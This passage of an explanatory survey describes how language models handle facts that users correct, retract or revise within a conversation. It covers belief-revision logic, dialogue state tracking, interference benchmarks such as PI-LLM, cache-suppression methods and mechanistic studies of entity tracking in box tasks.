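# How language models handle facts a user revises partway through a conversation

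## What it means to revise a fact in a conversation

A large language model is a program trained on a large amount of text to predict the next word. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. People write to them much as they talk to each other, so they correct themselves, change their minds and pass on news. When a user revises a fact in one of these ways, the conversation contains two versions of it, and the assistant has to act on the right one.

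Suppose a user tells an assistant that the project meeting is on Tuesday. A few messages later the user writes "make that Thursday", and after some talk about the agenda asks for an email inviting the team. The email should say Thursday, because that is the *current value* of the meeting day, the value in force after everything said so far. Tuesday is an *old value*, which the user has replaced but which remains in the conversation. An email that invites people for Tuesday contains an *old-value error*, which some researchers call "stale binding".

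### Five situations

"Make that Thursday" leaves open why the day changed, and small differences in what the user writes can call for quite different emails.

| Situation | What happens after the user has given Tuesday | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|---|
| Self-correction | "Sorry, I meant Thursday." | Invite the team for Thursday |
| Change in the world | "We lost the room, so the meeting has moved to Thursday." | Give Thursday, and mention the move if people already have the old date |
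| Retraction | "Forget Tuesday, we haven't settled the day." | Name no day, or ask for one |
| Rejected proposal | "Could we do Thursday? Actually no, leave it." | Invite the team for Tuesday |
| Disagreeing sources | The assistant opens the office calendar, which shows Thursday | Ask which day is right before sending anything |

In a self-correction, the old value was never right, so the assistant must also discard anything it based on that value, such as a reminder for Monday evening. For *Exploring Conversational Adaptability*, Chen and Huang (2025) wrote test dialogues in which a traveller asks for a college to visit and then says "In fact, park." If later asked about the attraction, the model should answer "park", not "college and park". Some of the corrections name the mistake ("Should have been park, not college"), while others leave the model to infer which earlier word the new one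 replaces.

Logicians distinguish learning more about an unchanged world from learning that the world has changed. In *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it*, Katsuno and Mendelzon (1992) call the first "revision" and the second "update". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) gives the example of someone who knows that a table has either a book or a magazine on it, but not both. If they learn that there is a book, they can conclude that there is no magazine. They can't conclude this if they learn that somebody has since put a book there, because the magazine may already have been on the table. Similarly, suppose a user says that a meeting is on Tuesday, the day Anna comes into the office, and later says that it is on Thursday. If the user misspoke the first time, Anna comes in on Thursday. If the meeting moved, Anna's day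 is still Tuesday, so the assistant has no reason to expect her at the meeting, and "Tuesday" is still the correct answer to a question about the original date. A looser definition suits conversations, where a *revision* is any user message that replaces one value or requirement with another, for either reason.

A *retraction* withdraws a fact or requirement without replacing it. Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, use the term for cases where a user starts with extra conditions on a task and later drops some of them. If a user retracts the statement that a meeting is on Tuesday, an assistant can go wrong by still using Tuesday or by choosing another day itself. The counterpart in logic is contraction, which requires that the withdrawn fact no longer follow from what is left. Deleting the statement may not be enough to meet this standard. If the user had also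 said that the meeting comes the day after Monday's board dinner, the assistant could still infer Tuesday. Contraction should also remove no more than necessary, so the meeting's room and agenda should stay the same.

When a user proposes a change and then rejects it, the latest value in the conversation is the wrong one. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *active intent* for the requirements that remain in effect, as opposed to everything the conversation mentions. In the paper's example, a user pricing a purchase of four bags suggests buying two instead. If the user then drops the idea, the answer stays at 300 dollars, and if the user adopts it, the answer falls to 150. The proposal has the same wording in both versions. A model that always used the latest value would handle every self-correction but get the rejected proposal wrong.

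When two sources disagree, nobody has withdrawn anything, so the order in which they arrived does little to show which is right. In the classical theory of belief change, the agent always accepts the new input. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes variants without this rule. In one, the agent accepts a contradicting sentence only if it has more epistemic value than the beliefs it would displace. In another, called merging, both sources count equally. For the email, the assistant might have good reason to prefer one source if the office treats its calendar as binding, or if the user has just spoken to whoever books the room. Without such a reason, the assistant should ask, since sending one more message is much less trouble for the team than a wrong invitation.

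### How a model reads the conversation

All five situations reach the model as text. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* describes a chat as "still just a sequence of tokens", where a token is a word or a piece of one. Software joins the messages into a single sequence and adds markers that show who wrote what. The *context* is all the text a model reads before producing its next words, including the whole conversation so far. Each new message goes on the end, and the earlier ones stay unless the application trims or summarises the history. By the time the user asks for the email, the context contains both days, and no marker shows that the first is out of date.

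Which day the model uses depends on *attention*, the mechanism by which it weights earlier positions in the context when it computes the next word. Current models descend from the transformer, a design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers, its representation, and refines that list through a stack of layers. In each layer every position produces a query (roughly, what it is looking for), a key (what it offers to others) and a content vector, which the transformer's designers call a "value", in a sense unrelated to current and old values. With the queries, keys and content vectors stacked into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, the formula is

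$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

For a single position $t$ in a model that writes from left to right, this comes to

$$\alpha_{t,i}=\frac{\exp\left(q_t\cdot k_i/\sqrt{d_k}\right)}{\sum_{j\le t}\exp\left(q_t\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k}\right)},\qquad o_t=\sum_{i\le t}\alpha_{t,i}\,v_i$$

The model takes the dot product of the query at position $t$ and the key at each position up to $t$ to get a matching score. It divides the scores by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key, to keep them in a moderate range. It then exponentiates the scores and normalizes them to get weights $\alpha$, and the output $o_t$ is the weighted average of the content vectors. The weights are positive and add up to one, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes them as a probability vector over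 the tokens that a position reads from.

A higher score for one position therefore leaves less weight for the others. If "Thursday" scores one point above "Tuesday", the two receive 73% and 27% of the weight, ignoring all other words. With a lead of three points, the split is 95% to 5%. The weight on "Tuesday", the old value, never drops to exactly zero. A real model also runs many such calculations in parallel in every layer, each with its own scores, so "Tuesday" can receive less weight than "Thursday" in one and more in another.

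The sums stop at $t$ because a mask blocks every later position. The representation of "Tuesday" therefore depends only on that word and what came before it. In *Lost with a Map*, Dokme and Heck (2026) point out that later tokens cannot revise the representation of an earlier mention. When the user writes "make that Thursday", the model's representation of the Tuesday message does not change, and experiments find that both the old and new values are still readable inside the model. Only later positions, such as the one where the email begins, can reflect the change.

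Only the mask in the formula depends on word order, so designers have to supply position information separately. The model has to learn in training that a later statement usually overrides an earlier one, and when it doesn't. Dokme and Heck summarize the process as append, select and deploy. Information accumulates, and the model has to determine which of it applies and then act on the result.

### Systems that kept a table

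When a user revised a fact, older booking systems overwrote the old value. They kept an explicit table of what the user currently wanted, with a fixed set of slots that each held one value. Researchers call keeping this table correct *dialogue state tracking*. *Do you follow me?* (2022), a survey of the field, gives "book day = Friday" as an example of a slot and its value. A slot's value is "none" when the user has set no goal for it, and "don't care" when the user has no preference.

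The field's shared tests included changing goals from early on. *The Second Dialog State Tracking Challenge* (Henderson, Thomson and Williams, 2014) describes a competition built on phone calls to a restaurant finder. Callers in the previous competition, on bus timetables, were assumed to want one fixed journey. In the second, a caller might start out wanting Chinese food and end up wanting Italian. To prompt such changes, the organisers sometimes asked their paid callers to find more than one restaurant, or to request a type of food that the database lacked so that they had to pick another. Around 40% of the dialogues contain a change, nearly always of food. The correct value for each slot, such as area or price, is the one the user asserted most recently. In the sample dialogue, a caller wants a cheap place in the north, hears a suggestion, and then asks for something similar in the south,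 so the area becomes south and the price stays cheap.

One of the organisers' simple baseline trackers kept, for each slot, the suggestion with the highest speech-recognition confidence so far. This design caused old-value errors, because a mumbled correction could not replace a clearly spoken first choice. Another baseline discounted its earlier belief at each turn before adding the new evidence, so a correction could replace the earlier value.

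*Efficient Dialogue State Tracking by Selectively Overwriting Memory* (Kim, Yang and colleagues, 2019) makes overwriting explicit. It uses a table with 30 slots, and at every turn a classifier picks one of four operations for each slot: carry the entry over, update it, delete it, or set it to "don't care". If one slot held the meeting day, "make that Thursday" would call for an update and "forget Tuesday" for a deletion, while a rejected proposal should leave the entry unchanged. The system reads only the previous turn, the current turn and the table, so an overwritten value soon disappears from its input. When a language model reads the full history, the old value stays in its input.

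*Dialogue State Tracking with Multi-Level Fusion of Predicted Dialogue States and Conversations* (2021) presents a test set for deletion, made up of 800 dialogues in which a slot has to become empty again, as when the restaurant name is "rice house" at the sixth turn and "None" at the seventh. Other test sets rarely included users who changed their minds. In *Oh My Mistake!*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2021) objected that benchmark conversations had become too simple in this respect, and used templates to add "turnback" utterances to them.

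A table with one value per slot cannot record that the user and the calendar disagree, and an update erases the original day. Its designers also have to foresee every slot. A general-purpose language model can take in any wish a user can put into words, including "Thursday, unless Anna is away". However, it has no separate record of the current value unless a developer adds *external memory*, meaning notes or records that the system keeps outside the context and consults later.

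### Scoring the answers

Anyone can look up the day stored in a table, but researchers have to infer which day a language model holds from what it writes. *When Context Changes* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) sorts answers into four groups: the current value, an old value, another item's value, and everything else, including values the model invented. In one of its examples, a user's meal preference changes from gluten-free to Mediterranean. "Mediterranean" is then the current value, "gluten-free" is an old one, and the user's taste in music is another item's value.

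Accuracy counts the last three groups together as errors. If two models each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly, they get the same score, even if the first model's 30 errors are all old values and the second's are music preferences and made-up diets. The first model finds the right item but picks the wrong version, so a fix would have to help it choose between versions. The second has trouble finding the item. Even so, the error counts need careful interpretation. If a conversation has mentioned six meeting days, five of them old, a model that picked one of the six at random would be wrong five times in six, and every error would count as an old value.

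Free-text answers are harder to sort. An email saying that the meeting "has moved from Tuesday to Thursday" is correct but contains both days, so a search for "Tuesday" would misclassify it. Chen and Huang first match spelling variants and synonyms ("moderately-priced" counts as "moderate"), then compare the answer with the old and new requests, and leave it unclassified if they cannot tell which it reflects. Calculations are easier to score. Chen and colleagues work out a reference answer for both versions of each task, so in the bag example, an answer of 300 dollars after the user has settled on two bags can be traced to the old value.

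A wrong answer can also have causes unrelated to the revision, and researchers use three tools to narrow them down.

A *single-turn control* states the whole task in one message, to separate the effect of conversation from the difficulty of the task. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, use the original instruction as one control and a bullet list of the fragments they would otherwise reveal turn by turn as another. If a model succeeds with both and fails only in the conversation, rewording the instruction did not cause the failure.

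A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a piece of information, such as the current meeting day, from a model's activations. Activations are the numbers the model computes on the way to an answer. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the model may not use it.

*Masking* tests whether a model uses a particular stretch of text, such as the word "Tuesday", to produce its answer. Researchers stop later positions from attending to that stretch and check whether the answer changes more than when they block an unrelated stretch of the same length.

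## Overwriting the same value many times

The simplest way to test whether a model uses the current value is to replace a value repeatedly and then ask for the latest one. Psychologists ran similar experiments on people long before language models existed. Participants learn to answer a cue word with one word, and later learn a different answer to the same cue. They then have trouble recalling the newer answer because of *proactive interference*, in which earlier values of an item make its latest value harder to recall. In *retroactive interference*, the newer value makes the earlier ones harder to recall.

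Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, turned the experiment into a test for language models called PI-LLM. The model reads a stream of values for a set of named items and then has to give the latest value of each. A stream with two items and four values each could look like this:

> tools: hook remover; landform: moraine; tools: plunger; landform: plain; tools: ruler; landform: valley; tools: hammer; landform: dune

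The correct answers are "hammer" and "dune". The main experiment uses 46 items with 3 to 400 values each, so the longest streams contain 18,400 pairs. The pairs appear in random order, except that no item gets two values in a row. The prompt names the items before and after the stream, so it is clear what the model should look for.

Wang and Sun finished their experiments in May 2025, on models with 0.6 billion to more than 600 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). Accuracy fell roughly in a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of $n$, the number of values per item:

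$$\text{accuracy}\approx a-b\log n$$

Accuracy therefore falls by about the same number of percentage points each time $n$ doubles, so going from 3 values to 6 lowers it about as much as going from 200 to 400. The largest models declined slowly and still had fairly high accuracy at 400. The medium-sized models also started with perfect scores, but all except one fell to zero.

More values also make the text longer, and length alone could make it harder to search. To rule this out, Wang and Sun kept the stream at 46 items with a fixed number of values each, either 125 or 350, and varied only how many items they asked about. Llama 4 Maverick, a model from Meta, got nearly 100% right when it had to report two items and less than 5% when it had to report all 46. The stream's length can't explain this difference because it did not change.

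When the updates came in strict sequence instead of mixed order, accuracy stayed almost perfect up to some number of updates and then dropped abruptly to near zero. The gradual decline is therefore partly a result of the mixed order. With strict sequence, larger models in the same family handled more updates before the drop.

### Telling the model to ignore earlier values

People can discard information on request, at least to some extent, so Wang and Sun tested whether models can too. Late in the stream, they inserted an instruction to forget all previous updates to an item. With 100 values per item, this raised accuracy by less than 10 points, and it made GPT-4.1 mini less accurate. Many of the remaining errors were values from just before the instruction. Announcing a new session in plain words also did little. Asking the model to work out first where the answers would be didn't help much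 either, and models could correctly identify that the answers were at the end and still fail to give them.

Inserting a fake exchange worked much better. In it, a user asks for the current values, an assistant replies with made-up ones, and the user then introduces the rest of the stream as a new task. With this exchange inserted, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well on 150 values per item as it normally did on 30 to 45. The trick has little practical use because it makes the model give less weight to everything before the exchange, including information the user may still need.

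Other prompts have had modest success on a smaller scale. Qiao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Retrieval Bias Under Multiple In-Context Knowledge Updates in Large Language Models*, used 164 real facts that had changed over time, such as who was president of Italy, with about nine values each on average. Llama 3.1 8B named the first value correctly in 96% of cases and the latest in 76%. Two worked examples raised accuracy on the latest value to 85%, as did a prompt to treat the values as a chain of updates. Labelling the earlier values obsolete raised it only to 77%. Qwen2.5-7B named the latest value correctly in 88% of cases to begin with, and no prompt improved that by more than one point.

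### First values and latest values

Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, measured both kinds of interference. They gave 39 models streams of 46 items with 3 to 300 values each, and asked for either the first value of every item or the latest, using identical streams for both questions.

Average accuracy on latest values fell from 94% with 3 values per item to 3% with 300. Accuracy on first values also started at 94%, was 96% with 50 values, and fell to 25% with 300. Every model scored better overall on first values than on latest values. The averages with 300 values need some caution, because 300 values for each of 46 items make 13,800 pairs, far more than fit into the context window of GPT-3.5 Turbo (about 16,000 tokens), one of the 39 models.

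Chattaraj and Raj also sorted the wrong answers, adding those of 15 models that had completed only part of the test.

| Type of error | When asked for the first value | When asked for the latest value |
|---|---|---|
| No value given | 50.8% | 42.5% |
| Another value of the same item | 46.0% | 56.1% |
| A value of another item | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| An invented value | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| A near match | 1.8% | 0.7% |

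When the question is about the latest value, any other value of the same item is an old one, so 56.1% of these errors are old-value errors. Models almost never made up a value, whereas Wang and Sun saw models return more values from outside the stream as the number of updates grew. Users would have trouble noticing either kind of error, since more than 97% of the wrong answers Chattaraj and Raj collected showed no sign of uncertainty.

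Models differed widely around these averages. Chattaraj and Raj gave each model an endurance score, which is the area under its curve of accuracy against the number of values per item, with the number of values on a logarithmic scale. The maximum score is about 188. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 178.4 for first values and 170.3 for latest values. OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, scored 186.4 for first values but only 22.0 for latest values. A model would score 22.0 if it answered everything correctly with 3 values per item and nothing correctly with 10 or more. OpenAI's o4-mini also scored 22.0 for latest values, so both models probably failed in this way.

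### Listing 46 answers at once

Old values alone can't easily explain a collapse that early, since o1 could still name every first value in a stream of 13,800 pairs. Both tests also require the model to list 46 answers, and several results suggest that this requirement causes many of the failures.

In Wang and Sun's own control, Llama 4 Maverick made almost no mistakes when it had to report only two items, even though each still had at least 124 old values. For this model, nearly all of the loss appeared only when it had to report more items. Wang and Sun count extra items as another form of interference that uses up the same limited resource. That may be right, but it is a broader claim than saying that an item's old values hide its current one.

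Missing answers also make up 42.5% of the errors on latest values, and a model that leaves out an item has not confused its old and new values. Chattaraj and Raj also found that with 200 or more values per item, a typical run was either more than 85% correct or less than 5% correct. If the model confused the values of each item independently, most runs would score near its average. The split suggests that something affects the whole list, such as how the model approaches the task.

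Tests with a single item avoid the problem. Qiao and colleagues gave models one cue with 32 to 512 successive values, using arbitrary words so that the models could not rely on what they had learned in training. The gap between first and latest values grew quickly up to 128 values and levelled off at around 256 for many models. In smaller Llama and Qwen models it often exceeded 60 points, so old values cause errors even without a long list. But GPT-5 nano had only a small gap, while its endurance score of 21.0 for latest values is the third lowest in Chattaraj and Raj's sample. The tests differ most obviously in the number of answers, but also in wording and vocabulary.

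Newer models do very well when they have to report only one item. In September 2026, Guo and colleagues published results from 36 long conversations in which an identifier, such as a meeting room number, had 256 old values. GPT-4o gave the current value in 3 of them, or 4 when it could write a sentence of reasoning first. It solved all 36 control conversations, where the earlier updates concerned a different record. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered all 36 questions correctly, and DeepSeek V4 Pro answered 34. These three models reasoned before answering, but in Wang and Sun's earlier test, three of four reasoning models did no better than their ordinary counterparts, and reasoning models often ran out of output space beyond about 100 values per item.

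Recent models still often fail when each update depends on the ones before it. Guo and colleagues wrote logs of 2,048 operations that move parcels or software files between 16 slots, then asked what one slot contained at the end. Without tools, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly. Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18 correctly and reached the output limit on another 9. Both models got all 40 right when the prompt stated the final contents. Finding the last line that mentions a slot is not enough to answer the question, because what that line puts in the slot depends on earlier moves. These logs therefore test calculation over a long history as much as the ability to ignore old values.

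### Model size and precision

The two PI-LLM papers differ on whether larger models are better at giving the latest values. Wang and Sun compared 30 openly available models and found that size class predicted endurance, while context window length did not. The two factors together explained 26% of the variation. In Chattaraj and Raj's sample, size explained 49% of the variation for first values but only 6% for latest values, which was not statistically significant.

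Some of the disagreement probably comes from the figures used for model size. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish parameter counts, so Chattaraj and Raj used estimates, including the same 2.5 trillion parameters for GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano. Their sample also contains many mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Wang and Sun found that these models often performed like much smaller ones.

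In Chattaraj and Raj's results for the Llama 3 models, which have known sizes and use all their parameters, endurance scores for latest values rise from 1.0 at 1 billion parameters to 57.1 at 8 billion and 87.1 at 70 billion, then fall to 57.2 at 405 billion. Qiao and colleagues, however, found the 405-billion model among the most reliable with a single cue. Size thus seems to help within a family, at least up to a point, but it is a weaker guide to differences between companies' models. All seven Claude models in the sample, including the small Haiku versions, scored higher for latest values than any other model, which suggests that differences in training matter too.

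Compressing a model can make it worse at this task without changing its parameter count. Quantization, for example, saves memory by storing each weight with fewer bits, often 4 or 8 instead of 16. In *Compress and Forget*, Shahrabi-Farahani and Rahmati (2026) repeatedly replaced a single attribute of a person, such as their mood or occupation, and asked three small models for the latest value. They made their main comparison at the number of values where each model's accuracy was closest to 50%.

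| Model | Successive values | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64 | 81.0% | 80.0% | 68.3% |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 16 | 44.0% | 42.2% | 37.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 8 | 61.8% | 57.6% | 54.0% |

The losses were statistically significant in all three models at 4 bits, and in Mistral and Phi at 8 bits. Averaging over all attributes and numbers of values would have mostly hidden the problem, since Qwen's accuracy by that measure fell only from 97.6% to 96.5%. When the values were words, more than 99% of the errors were old values, a much higher share than in the tests with 46 items. When the values were numbers, such as temperatures or stock prices, the 4-bit models' losses did not grow as values accumulated. Shahrabi-Farahani and Rahmati suggest that coarser weights make words of similar meaning harder to distinguish, though they did not examine the models' activations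 to check. They tested only one quantization library, bitsandbytes, so other methods may behave differently.

### The comparison with working memory

Wang and Sun interpret their results as a limit on working memory, the small store in which people briefly hold and manipulate information. People who resist proactive interference well tend to have a larger working memory. In models, accuracy falls as the number of updates, the number of items or the length of each value increases. The effect of length resembles the difficulty people have remembering long words. When values grew from one word to ten words joined together, accuracy dropped below 40% in every model.

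The analogy is imperfect because a person in a memory experiment has to recall words that are no longer in view, whereas the model's context still contains the whole stream. A closer human counterpart would be someone looking up the last entry for each item on a printed list, which is tedious but doesn't test memory. Guo and colleagues use the comparison more cautiously, as a source of hypotheses. They borrow psychology's distinction between information that is available and information that a person can access at the moment, because a model's activations can contain the current value while the model answers with an old one.

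Chattaraj and Raj found a correlation of only 0.21 between models' scores for recalling first values and latest values, which could be due to chance. If a single capacity governed performance, models that are good at one should also be good at the other. They also point out that people in comparable experiments usually have more trouble with the older answer than the newer one, though this depends on the details of the experiment. Models show the reverse pattern. In the experiments that Wang and Sun cite, people's recall levels off as old values accumulate, while the models' recall kept declining.

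The effect of the fake exchange is also hard to reconcile with a fixed capacity. The exchange left every old value in the context and still improved accuracy considerably, so how the conversation presents the old values matters as well as how many there are. "Working memory" is a reasonable name for this pattern of results, but it doesn't explain the pattern.

### Suppressing old values in the cache

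Since instructions do so little, another approach is to change what the model can attend to. As a model reads, it stores the keys and content vectors of earlier tokens in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them. In *Learning to Forget*, Xie (2026) proposes SleepGate, a method for weakening outdated cache entries. The idea comes from sleep, when the brain is thought to weaken some connections and strengthen others by replaying recent experiences.

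SleepGate has three parts. A tagger looks for entries that a later entry on the same subject has replaced. A small network, the forgetting gate, then gives each entry $i$ a retention score $r_i$ between 0 and 1. A third part can merge related entries into a summary, but the version that Xie tested instead reads the text a second time and adds a penalty to each attention score:

$$b_i = 5\log r_i$$

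An entry with a retention score of 1 keeps its full weight. A score of 0.01 gives a penalty of about −23, which divides the entry's weight relative to the others by roughly ten billion.

Xie trained a transformer with 793,000 parameters on streams of values for a single item. With SleepGate, it gave the latest value 99.5% of the time after 5 values and 97% after 10, but only 16.5% after 30, when 62% of its answers were old values. Xie attributes part of this failure to the combined weight of many suppressed entries. However, 29 entries with a penalty of −23 would have almost no weight even combined, so the gate more likely failed to give them low scores.

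The same transformer with an ordinary cache never got above 9%. It scored only 8% even when the stream contained a single value and no others to confuse it with, so it had not learned the basic task. SleepGate's much higher score is therefore weak evidence that it handles interference better. Xie presents the experiment as a proof of concept and has not yet tried the method on a full-sized model or on natural text.

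Hiding old entries can also remove information the model still needs. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Positions Are Not Facts*, tested eight models on pairs of records. For example, the first record might give a duration of 12 hours, and the second a duration of 18 with a note to use the earlier unit. When they hid the whole first record, all eight models preferred the new number more strongly, but six gave fewer complete answers. Some left out "hours" or gave the wrong unit, and others did not stop writing. When Zhou and colleagues hid only the old number, every model answered all 60 questions correctly.

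Deleting outdated records can make a model worse at answering questions about the past. In another of their tasks, where answers depended on chains of facts, Zhou and colleagues deleted these records and recomputed the cache. Qwen3-32B's accuracy on current facts rose from 82% to 93%, but its accuracy on earlier facts fell from 97% to 41%.

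## Moving and removing objects in a described scene

When a user overwrites a value, the latest statement contains the whole answer, but when a user adds, removes or moves items, the assistant has to combine several statements. For example, a user might add a projector to the equipment list for Tuesday's meeting, remove a screen, and move a microphone from Thursday's list to Tuesday's. No single message contains Tuesday's updated list, so the assistant has to work it out from the original list and all three changes.

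*Entity Tracking in Language Models* (Kim and Schuster, 2023) introduced the boxes task to study this ability. A text describes the contents of seven boxes, then lists up to 12 instructions that add new objects to a box, remove objects, or move them between boxes. The model has to say what a box contains at the end. In the following example, boxes 3 to 6 never change.

| Step | Box 0 | Box 1 | Box 2 |
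|---|---|---|---|
| Starting description | key | lamp | cup, map |
| Put the ring into Box 1 | key | lamp, ring | cup, map |
| Remove the cup from Box 2 | key | lamp, ring | map |
| Move the key from Box 0 to Box 1 | empty | lamp, ring, key | map |

The correct answer to a question about Box 1 is the lamp, the ring and the key. Moving the key revises its location, with Box 0 as the old value, and removing the cup is a retraction.

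### Early scores and training on code

When Kim and Schuster tested Flan-T5, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 in 2023, only the GPT-3.5 models could track the boxes. Their training data included large amounts of code. Writing correct code requires keeping track of variables, so Kim and Schuster suspected that training on code had made the difference.

*Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal, 2024) compared models with versions trained further on code to test whether such training improves entity tracking. The code versions of Llama 2 13B, Llama 2 70B and DeepSeek 7B did consistently better, while extra training on mathematics helped little or not at all. The paper reports separate scores for boxes that no instruction affects, because a model can copy their contents from the starting description. The original Llama 7B got 98% of these boxes right,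 but only 4% of the boxes whose contents had changed. The best model in the comparison, a 70-billion-parameter Code Llama trained to follow instructions, reached 65% on changed boxes.

These scores are now mainly of historical interest. Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar (2025) found that GPT-4 and Llama 3 could track changing states, especially when they reasoned in writing. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) reports that even models with fewer than a billion parameters can follow entities through natural stories, a task on which people also make many mistakes. The artificial format of numbered boxes therefore probably caused part of the early difficulty.

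### Updating while reading or gathering when asked

A model could arrive at the right answer in two ways. It might update the scene as it reads, so that its activations contain the contents of every box by the time the instructions end, or it might gather the relevant text only after the question names a box. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) looked for evidence of each in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, mostly in Code Llama 13B, with further experiments on Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 2 2B.

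The models had to continue a text ending in a phrase such as "Box 1 contains the". Tang and colleagues trained two sets of probes at the final "the", each with one probe for every object that could appear. The whole-scene probes predicted which box, if any, held the object. The queried-box probes predicted only whether the object was in the box named in that phrase. For objects that the text mentioned, the whole-scene probes' accuracy stayed below 0.3 (chance was about 0.12), while the queried-box probes reached almost 0.9 (chance was about 0.5).

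This gap suggests that the model assembles most of the answer after it reads the question. The figure of 0.9 somewhat overstates the probes' success, since most of the mentioned objects are not in the queried box and a probe can score well by usually predicting that an object is absent. Still, the queried-box probes in Code Llama detected 63% of the objects that were in the box, and 57% of the objects they reported were really there. Similar probes at the box number in each instruction detected only 29%, and 13% of their reports were correct. Simple probes can't rule out that the model also stores the whole scene in a more complicated form.

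Tang and colleagues then checked whether the model applies the instructions one at a time in successive layers once it has the question. If it did, the box's earlier contents should be readable in earlier layers than its final contents. They didn't find this order, so the model seems to combine the relevant instructions in parallel.

Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, found a similar process in a simpler task. The model reads that Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. It then reads that the items in R and S are swapped, and must say what R contains. Earlier research had found that models mark a box and its object with a shared internal label, so R and the rabbit might both have label 0, while S and the sock have label 1. A model could reassign the labels when it reads about the swap, or it could keep them and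 look for label 1 instead of label 0 when the question mentions R.

To distinguish these possibilities, Oh and Demberg copied activations between runs on slightly different texts and checked whether the answer changed accordingly. Copying activations at the answer position had a stronger effect than copying those at the end of the swap sentence. Information about the sock also reached the answer from the word's original position, without passing through a new description of Box R. The models therefore seem to keep the original pairs and redirect the search when they reach the question. If the redirection fails, the search leads to the rabbit, which would be an old-value error.

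Gemma 2 9B has 672 attention heads, which perform attention calculations in parallel, and it can track most swaps with a small fraction of them. Oh and Demberg kept the outputs of 38 heads and replaced the other heads' outputs with averages. The model still chose the right object 89% of the time, compared with 100% for the full model and 34% for random sets of 38 heads. Oh and Demberg found comparable circuits in Gemma 3 12B, Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, although the Gemma and Llama models represent the labels somewhat differently. The study covers only swaps, so it doesn't show how these models add or remove objects.

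### The remove tag

Models handle an added object much as they handle one in the original description. Tang and colleagues found that the model links the new object to its box within the "put" instruction, then uses information about the object's position to retrieve it to answer the question. The attention heads that do the linking are partly different from those used for the original description, but they pass on the position in the same form. Removal is different because the statement that the object is in the box remains in the text, and the model has to avoid naming that object.

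To see how the model does this, Tang and colleagues measured the score it gave the removed object as a possible next word, with and without the "remove" instruction. Adding the instruction raised the scores of most objects in the text, but it raised the removed object's score the least, so that object fell in the ranking. The object also fell, though not as far, when the question and the instruction were about different boxes.

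Tang and colleagues explain this with a *remove tag*, information in the activations that marks an object as removed. Probes could read the tag at two places in the instruction, the word for the object and the number of the box. They then erased the tag at one place at a time. Erasing it at the object word made the model name the removed object again, but erasing it at the box number had no such effect. The activations at the box number show which box the object left, but the model doesn't use this information. It mostly relies on the tag at the object word, which suppresses the object everywhere.

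The usual boxes task hides the problem because it contains only one object of each kind. Once an instruction removes the cup, no box contains a cup, so suppressing the word "cup" everywhere gives the right answer. Tang and colleagues therefore wrote three tests, each with 300 texts, in which suppressing the object's name everywhere gives the wrong answer.

| Situation | Correct answer | Code Llama 13B omits the object | Llama 3.1 70B omits the object |
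|---|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3, but the instruction removes it from Box 0 | The hat is still in Box 3 | 84% | 49% |
| Boxes 0 and 3 each contain a pill, and the instruction removes the one in Box 0 | The other pill is still in Box 3 | 56% | 27% |
| One instruction removes the peach from Box 1, and the next puts it into Box 0 | The peach is in Box 0 | 62% | 1% |

The hat results could have another explanation. Someone who asks for the hat to be taken out of Box 0 may have the wrong box in mind, and a helpful listener might take it out of Box 3 instead. The test with two pills does not have this ambiguity, so it is better evidence that the suppression is too broad.

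Tang and colleagues also tried to repair the failures by erasing the tag in a single layer. In the best layer, this brought the hat back in 66% of the failed cases for the 13B model and 59% for the 70B model. For the pill, the figures were 73% and 74%, so the tag seems to cause most of the failures in both tests. For the peach, the repair fixed only 24% of the 13B model's failures. This model also has to recognise that the "put" instruction came after the "remove" instruction, and erasing the tag doesn't help with that. The 70B model's repair rate was 50%, but it failed in only about three of the 300 texts, too few for that rate to be informative.

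The repair is more useful for confirming the diagnosis than for solving the problem, because a developer would have to know which tags to erase. Erasing all of them would bring back objects that the user really did remove.

It is uncertain how far the findings apply to current models. Code Llama dates from 2023 and is weak at the task. In the format that Tang and colleagues used for most experiments, it listed the contents of changed boxes correctly less than 30% of the time, even with empty boxes excluded. Many of their experiments therefore used only texts for which its first answer was right. Llama 3.1 70B, from 2024, is much better. After two worked examples, it got 91% of boxes right when one instruction affected them and 57% when seven did. It showed the same pattern of tags. All these models, and the smaller ones that Oh and Demberg studied, answered immediately. A model that writes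 out its reasoning first may handle removals differently.

### Withdrawing something and restoring it

Suppose a user lists a projector for both Tuesday's meeting and Thursday's workshop, then writes "take the projector off Tuesday's list". This resembles the test with two pills, so a model that relies on a remove tag might take the projector off both lists, breaking the rule that a retraction should remove no more than necessary.

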